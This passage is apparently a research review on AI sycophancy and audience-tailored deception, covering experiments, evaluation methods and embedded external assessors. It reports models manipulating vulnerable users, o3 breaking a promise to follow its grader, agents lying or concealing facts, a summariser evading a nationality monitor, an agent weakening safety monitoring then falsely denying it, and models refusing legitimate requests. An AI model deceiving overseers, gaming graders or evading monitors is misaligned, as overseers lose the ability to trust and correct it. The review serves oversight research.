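It is less clear that the models were flattering anyone. The adviser in the theory knows more than its overseers, whereas a model in this test knows only what the narrator has told it. An honest judge could reach different verdicts after hearing two one-sided accounts, especially if the retelling drops facts that count against the new narrator. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week project, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the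 measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but the problem remained substantial.

Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be a party to the conflict. This hardly changed the verdicts. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. But the share in which GPT-4o offered emotional support to both sides fell from 69% to 29%. Who is asking therefore seems to affect how much emotional support the models offer, but their verdicts depend mostly on which side's account they are given.

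If so, the two parties would gain more by giving the model both accounts than by comparing its answers afterwards. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, but they asked GPT-4o to write two opposite perspectives before users saw its advice. Without this instruction, GPT-4o accepted the user's framing on general advice questions 34 percentage points more often than human advisers did. With it, GPT-4o did so 9 points less often than the advisers. Cheng and colleagues warn that users may not want two opposing views, especially on sensitive topics.

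### Tailoring to a known user

A model can tailor its answers more closely if it has information about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 queries each on average. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a profile summarising the information the chatbot had gathered about the student. With the profile, agreement with the user rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1.

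Part of the increase may have come from having any earlier conversation at all, since made-up conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The students' ratings of political explanations are better evidence of tailoring. The explanations moved towards a student's own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could correctly infer those views from the conversations. Two colleagues with opposite politics could therefore get noticeably different accounts of the same issue from one assistant, without either of them asking for a slant. (How much a model flatters can also depend on whether people reach it through a consumer app or a programming interface, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).)

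### Learning whom to mislead

Models may learn to be agreeable from the ratings that developers use in training. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,445 advice questions, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings slightly more often than the rejected ones (38% versus 33%).

Training can also teach a model to mislead some users and not others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

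This would be hard to catch by comparing messages at random. A random pair of users would include a vulnerable one only about 4% of the time, and an auditor would have to read 35 users' conversations for an even chance of including one. The auditor would do better to compare what a model tells a user who seems vulnerable with what it tells others who ask the same thing.

The result does not establish that the models planned anything. Smith and colleagues compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog misleads its owner, but it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by checking whether the dog behaves differently when the owner is plainly sceptical. The equivalent test for a model would change only what it has reason to believe about its audience.

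### When the grader and the developer disagree

Two years after Williams and Carroll, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test of this kind on a model from a real training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model follows its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers during training, when the grader's preferences differ from those of users or developers.

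They first generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the copies' behaviour. If they had put the preferences in a prompt, the model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested.

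The documents had to describe two parties with opposite preferences, because a model that read only about the grader's preference might have followed it after inferring that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it often failed to show that the model trained to please users put them ahead of the grader.

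In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish a coding task without it. The table shows how often early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
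| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually did what the documents said the grader rewarded, even when the preferences were reversed. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version described its plan as "explicit deception" in its written reasoning, then broke the promise.

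In tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, the grader's influence grew during training, while results in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. This makes it less likely that the late version had just absorbed the fake documents better. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations and found none that accounted for the results. However, these versions of o3 had not gone through safety training, so the percentages may not apply to models that companies release.

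The late version of o3 behaved as if the grader mattered more than any other reader. Copying a user or a manager into its messages would then do little by itself to constrain what it said. A grader that rewarded honesty might protect all the other readers, as in one-sided discipline. This protection would be weaker when the model had reason to believe that no grader was reading its messages.

The experiment shows that o3's honesty depended on beliefs about who rewarded what. It doesn't show that the model made false promises because of what the supervisor would believe. To test that, a researcher would have to vary the supervisor's beliefs.

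### Does it matter what the listener already knows?

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two fairly small open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had bought shares after an inside tip. A manager, Amy, then asked whether the system had received non-public information before the announcement. Amy already knew about the tip in one version of the prompt and knew only what the system reported in the other.

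Shkolnikov measured the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" before it produced an answer. When Amy did not already know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. The probabilities in both models therefore depended on whether the answer could mislead her. A purely agreeable model would have no obvious reason to show this difference, since the prompt did not specify that Amy would prefer either answer.

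The averages combine two ways of wording the question that gave very different results. When the question was framed positively, Amy's ignorance raised concealment by 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. When it was framed negatively, the increases were 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen. A strategic adviser should take account of what Amy knows under either framing.

The models were also poor at pursuing the goal in the prompt. Telling Gemma to maximise returns raised concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, and by 3 points even when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not properly registered the payoffs. Spelling out the tactic of hiding the tip had a much larger effect, raising concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen compared with giving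 them only a motive to hide it.

These two models were therefore sensitive to what the listener knows, which is one component of strategic deception, but they did not reliably calculate what they would gain by lying. The theory's predictions about discipline depend on that calculation. The predictions may fit larger models better, but Shkolnikov did not test any.

An overseer could try to use this sensitivity by independently checking some reports without letting the model know which ones. This might be more useful than telling the model that the facts are already known, because an overseer who really does know them learns nothing from a candid answer.

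### Reasons given in front of everyone

No published experiment seems to have given a language model the same facts and overseers while varying only whether its messages were private or public. Adapting Battaglini and Makarov's coin game for this purpose would require little more than replacing the student adviser with a model and adding a version with two private messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues have already run a game of this general type with models as advisers, but with a single listener.

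Such an experiment could also help separate agreeableness from strategy. Suppose the budget officer hopes to hear that the project is unsafe and the safety officer hopes to hear that it is safe. A strategic adviser should tell the truth in public if its payoffs fit mutual discipline, and lie if they don't. An agreeable model cannot please both officers with one clear statement, so it might become vague whatever payoffs the researchers assigned.

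The nearest evidence concerns what AI agents say in a group channel. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which four employees each have an AI agent, and the agents settle who will do which task. Alice and Carol are both data scientists, and one of them must work with Bob while the other takes a different task. Their agents learn from private messages that both women refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, and that they want this kept confidential. Another agent chairs the discussion and presses any agent that turns down a task to name the real obstacle.

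An agent in this position cannot simultaneously be honest about its reason, keep the secret, and get its employee the task she wants. It can stay honest and keep the secret by declining to explain, but this delays the work.

Taraz and colleagues ran the simulation with seven open-weight models, with 140 agents in total representing Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Forty-one of the 135 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task when she had privately said she wasn't. Another 66 misdirected their colleagues by presenting a true consideration as if it were their real reason. The other 28 did neither, mostly because they refused to explain. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

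The agents in these runs had a general instruction not to reveal what their employee had shared privately. Taraz and colleagues also tested agents without this instruction and agents with a stricter version of it.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misdirected only | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
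| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

(An agent could reveal the wish and still mislead its colleagues, so the first column overlaps with the others. A few agents never tried to avoid Bob.)

Adding the general instruction to keep secrets made deception more common. A stricter version almost eliminated disclosure without increasing deception further. More than half of the agents misled their colleagues even without any such instruction, so confidentiality accounts for some of the deception but not most of it.

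The agents resisted their colleagues' requests, so agreeableness towards the people in the channel does not explain the false claims. They did serve their own employee's wishes, but nobody had asked them to lie. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those 20 then argued themselves out of the doubt. In a separate comparison, an explicit instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf made almost no difference. With the instruction, 30 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 28 without it.

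A variation gives clearer evidence that the motive mattered. A colleague invited Alice to a meeting at the only time Bob was free. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the invitation and presented it as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. When she had no such wish, the agents usually asked the colleague to move the meeting. The same model made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main simulation, so a good record in one public setting does not reliably predict honesty in another.

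Farrell and Gibbons's model may explain why the group channel did not keep these agents honest. No one who read the channel gave an agent a reason to reveal the truth, and Bob was one of the readers. The same excuse would work on all of them, as with the safety officer and the site director.

The channel may even have discouraged honesty. Only five agents mentioned the harassment or a threat to quit over it, and most of them did so in private messages to the manager. This looks like subversion, but the evidence is thin. Taraz and colleagues' main experiments had no version in which agents explained themselves only in private, so they cannot show whether the agents would then have deceived their colleagues more or less.

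A public message can also convey more to some readers than to others. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language. This influenced the decision, but the monitor, which read the same summaries, did not catch it. Smith and colleagues point out that this could be a simple learned habit rather than a plan to fool the monitor.

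### A shared record or private sessions

Most of the disclosures about Bob appeared in a channel he could read, which shows a drawback of shared records. If an assistant kept all its conversations where every user could read them, it could not tell users different stories unnoticed, but it also could not keep their secrets.

Yang and colleagues measured this tension in Muses-Bench, a set of tests they gave to 26 models. It includes their salary database test, in which some people falsely claim permission to see the records. Each model gets a privacy score for withholding information from the wrong people and a usefulness score for helping the right ones, both out of 100.

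| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost no private information but often failed to answer people entitled to the information they asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely failed them but leaked more. GLM-5.3 did well at both protecting and sharing information, so a model need not give up much of one for the other. Models did worse in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

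Withholding information can make coordination harder even when nobody lies. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, the assistant had to find a time when everyone could meet. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85% of the time when people stated their full availability at the start and 75% when they revealed only part of it. An organisation that wants to check for tailoring therefore has to decide which facts everyone may see. It could put those facts in a shared record and let an auditor with full access compare the private sessions. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing permissions outside the model instead of relying on instructions given to it.

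An assistant may also serve one person while talking to another whose interests conflict with that person's. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in this role. (Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents of this kind.) In one example, an agent selling a car knows that the owner would accept $12,000 but wants to keep this from buyers. When a buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent says $12,000.

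Nine of the models failed in less than 20% of cases, either by giving away something like this or by refusing a legitimate request. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing. Li and Shi tried better instructions and extra training, but neither eliminated both problems. They attribute the leaks and concessions to the models' tendency to defer to the current speaker, which also leads them to flatter users. An agreeable assistant can therefore act against an absent overseer's interests without any plan to deceive. The remedy is a firmer rule about whom the assistant serves, since putting the buyer and the owner in one channel would immediately reveal the price.

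### Checking for contradictions

If a model gives two overseers different answers, it may not have lied to either of them. Shkolnikov asked models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Later questions about the choice got different answers because the model had not made one. Its state up to that point was identical in every run. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the answers agreed almost perfectly.

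Language models can also contradict themselves by chance, because they assign a probability to each possible next word and usually pick one partly at random. Shkolnikov asked questions about records that the model could read, and looked at cases where the usual settings left the false answer possible. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

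Overseers can allow for this by asking the same question several times for the same audience. Suppose a model contradicts itself in 10% of pairs of answers when the safety officer asks twice, and in 40% when the safety officer and the budget officer each ask once. The first figure measures how often the model is inconsistent anyway, and only the excess is evidence of tailoring. Even then, the officers should use the same wording and supply the same facts, or the comparison will have the same problem as the one-sided Reddit stories.

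### Training a model to answer everyone alike

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers. In *bias-augmented consistency training*, they ask a question in neutral terms and record the model's answer. They then add something that should be irrelevant, such as the user's opinion, and train the model to give the same answer. *Activation consistency training* instead makes the model's internal activity on the two versions of the question more alike.

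*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compared training on answers with training on internal activity. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). Training on answers protected better against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Training on internal activity had the advantage of barely changing how often the model refused harmless requests.

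Both methods copy the model's own response to the neutral question, and nobody has checked that response against the facts. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 safety questions correctly when an officer asks neutrally, but only 50 when the officer hints at a wrong answer. Perfect consistency training would raise the score from 50 to 70. The other 30 answers would still be wrong, and every officer would get the same wrong answers. If the officer's hints were usually right and had raised the score to 90, the training would lower it to 70. Consistency training therefore makes answers more accurate only when the influence it removes was making them less accurate.

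The usual measure of success also fails to detect answers that are consistently wrong. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares four methods on five models, measures how much more often a model gives a particular answer when the prompt nudges it that way. A model that gave the wrong answer every time, with or without the nudge, would score zero, the ideal result, so the paper also tracks accuracy on ordinary exam questions.

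The neutral answer is a sensible target for an agreeable model, because the prompt contains no user's opinion to flatter. But a strategically deceptive model's neutral answer might be false, and the training would then teach the model to repeat the falsehood to everyone. Africa and Mani found in 2026 that consistency training can worsen existing forms of misalignment. The training also covers only the differences between audiences that developers think to include. A model that learned to ignore users' opinions could still treat a grader differently from a user, unless its developers had trained it on that difference too.

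## AI systems in use and who can compare what they say

Most people use a language model through a company's website or app. Researchers who evaluate models usually use the *developer interface*, which lets a program send text straight to the model. The company may add instructions, filters or stored memories to the consumer version, so the same question can get a different answer there. Researchers and the public are then separate audiences, and neither normally sees what the model told the other.

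### One model, two interfaces

Alek Klem and Uwe Peters measured this gap in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In April and May 2026 they gave four models 1,000 of the paired Reddit stories that Cheng and colleagues had used, in which each side of a quarrel asks whether it was in the wrong. They submitted every pair through both interfaces, with each story in a fresh conversation. The table shows how often each model told both sides they were not in the wrong.

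| Model | Developer interface | Consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cleared both sides roughly twice as often through the consumer interface as through the developer interface, while DeepSeek did so about half as often. An evaluator using the developer interface would find DeepSeek by far the least consistent of the four, but people using the consumer interface would find it about as consistent as ChatGPT.

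Chance explains little of this gap. Klem and Peters ran each pair through the consumer interface three times, and in 91% of cases all three runs gave the same result. The retold stories sometimes leave out important details, but both interfaces received the same stories, so the omissions can't easily explain the gap either.

The models were also more lenient with people who were in the wrong. Klem and Peters gave them 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and let them answer at length. ChatGPT accepted the writer's framing in 63% of answers through the developer interface and 93% through the consumer one. Claude softened its criticism or guidance in 33% and 64%, respectively. These percentages are less reliable than the verdicts because GPT-4o scored the answers. In a sample where two human readers agreed about framing, GPT-4o matched them only 64% of the time and was much more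 likely to judge that a model had accepted the writer's framing.

Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the difference. Klem and Peters suggest that the consumer versions may include instructions to be warm and supportive. They also suggest that Chinese culture's emphasis on social harmony may favour consistent judgments in DeepSeek's case. But both DeepSeek interfaces come from the same Chinese company, so culture alone can't explain why they differ.

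Evaluators mostly test versions of AI systems that the public doesn't use. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on developer interfaces. Suppose both partners in 1,000 quarrelling couples separately consult ChatGPT-5.3 on its website. Based on developer-interface results, an evaluator would expect it to tell both partners they were right in about 204 cases, but the consumer results suggest about 446. Doubling every system's score wouldn't correct the error, because DeepSeek's score was lower on the consumer version.

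Test results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers, so they had to select the older model by hand to finish.

A company's settings could produce all of this tailoring without the model identifying who is reading, and the results don't show whether any company intended it. Two officers who get conflicting answers should therefore first check that they used the same interface. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing the consumer version directly, and Klem and Peters have released a program that does this through a web browser. This method is fragile because companies try to block automated visitors and often redesign their websites.

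### When the model suspects a test

Evaluators who use the same interface as the public may still not see how a model treats users, because the model can sometimes infer from a conversation that it is facing an evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was facing an evaluator in nearly every case of one alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it treats users.

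Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness as one of three reasons external testing should not be limited to finished models. The other two are that a model could do serious harm inside its developer's own systems before release, and that safety depends partly on the developer's procedures. An evaluator who sees only the final model cannot examine that earlier risk or those procedures.

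Asking the system what it did cannot safely replace records. ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

### Why contradictory advice would stay hidden

An overseer can check a false denial against a log of the agent's actions. It is harder to discover that a system has given two overseers conflicting advice about the same decision, because each piece of advice may look sound by itself.

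Suppose an assistant tells the budget officer that a pump needs replacing this year and tells the safety officer that it can run for another two years. Both officers get a complete and plausible answer, so neither has a reason to ask what the other heard. When they meet, each may present the assistant's answer as their own view, and their colleagues would see an ordinary disagreement between two departments.

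The company that runs the assistant may hold both conversations, but it would have to notice that two users were asking about the same pump, perhaps in different words and weeks apart. Random checks would rarely select both conversations, and privacy rules might stop a reviewer from reading them.

Even with both conversations, the reviewer would have to rule out innocent explanations for any discrepancy, such as chance or different facts. The number of discovered cases would therefore be weak evidence of how often AI systems tailor their messages.

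The organisation that employs the two officers is better placed to compare the advice they receive, because it knows which decisions they share. If it labelled every conversation with the decision it concerned, an auditor could retrieve all the advice on the pump together. A tamper-evident log would show whether anyone had removed any of it.

### METR at Anthropic

Outside assessors have gained access to some of AI developers' records. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company instead shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

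Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), but it cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster.

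This was a change from an exercise earlier in the year that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that METR marked in the text.

METR's access has already allowed one comparison of statements to different audiences, though the statements came from a company, not an AI system. Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report, and METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the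 true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two versions are consistent, since both put the best estimate below two. But the public got a firm limit, while METR got an estimate with its uncertainty, and only someone with both texts could see the difference. That difference mattered to METR's judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

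### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, during training, in tests and in use inside OpenAI.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.
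- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar problems.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research is best placed of the four to compare how a model behaves towards different audiences. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. The team could check, for example, whether a model that behaves well for testers also behaves well for the staff who use it every day.

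The table sets out the publication terms for the three arrangements that the assessors have described in most detail.

| Arrangement | What the assessor may publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, and whether they depended on redacted evidence | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, and how any redactions affect its conclusions | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
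| Transluce at OpenAI | One report, and what access it asked for and didn't get | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if a finding would teach people how to misuse a model, but users meanwhile keep relying on a system that the assessors know to be faulty.

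Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may tell readers that it declined.

Readers can learn something from such a refusal, much as an officer can learn from an adviser that fails to produce a certificate. Suppose 20% of the points that Apollo Research wants OpenAI to confirm would be damaging. Suppose also that OpenAI would refuse to confirm 90% of the damaging points, and 30% of the harmless ones to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the chance that a point is damaging from 20% to 43%, which is evidence but far from proof.

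Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about it. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report, so it can compare what Transluce found with what the public was allowed to read. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about OpenAI's restrictions.

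Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests and must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce takes no payment for the work and expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

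### Comparisons that nobody is assigned to make

OpenAI's first phase focuses on training and internal use, not on conversations with the public. It may reveal whether a model treats testers and OpenAI's staff differently. For now, comparing what evaluators and the public hear depends on researchers like Klem and Peters, who needed no special access but could only send test questions and couldn't see the models' answers to real users.

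Outside assessors also leave the public relying on their judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis, and that the evidence itself should be public. Anthropic's case for redaction is easier to accept for details of how it speeds up its research than for evidence of tailoring. Transcripts in which a model gives two people conflicting accounts of the same facts would seldom teach a competitor much. The stronger objection to publishing them is that it could violate the privacy of the people in the conversations, but an assessor could often prevent this by repeating the test with invented users.
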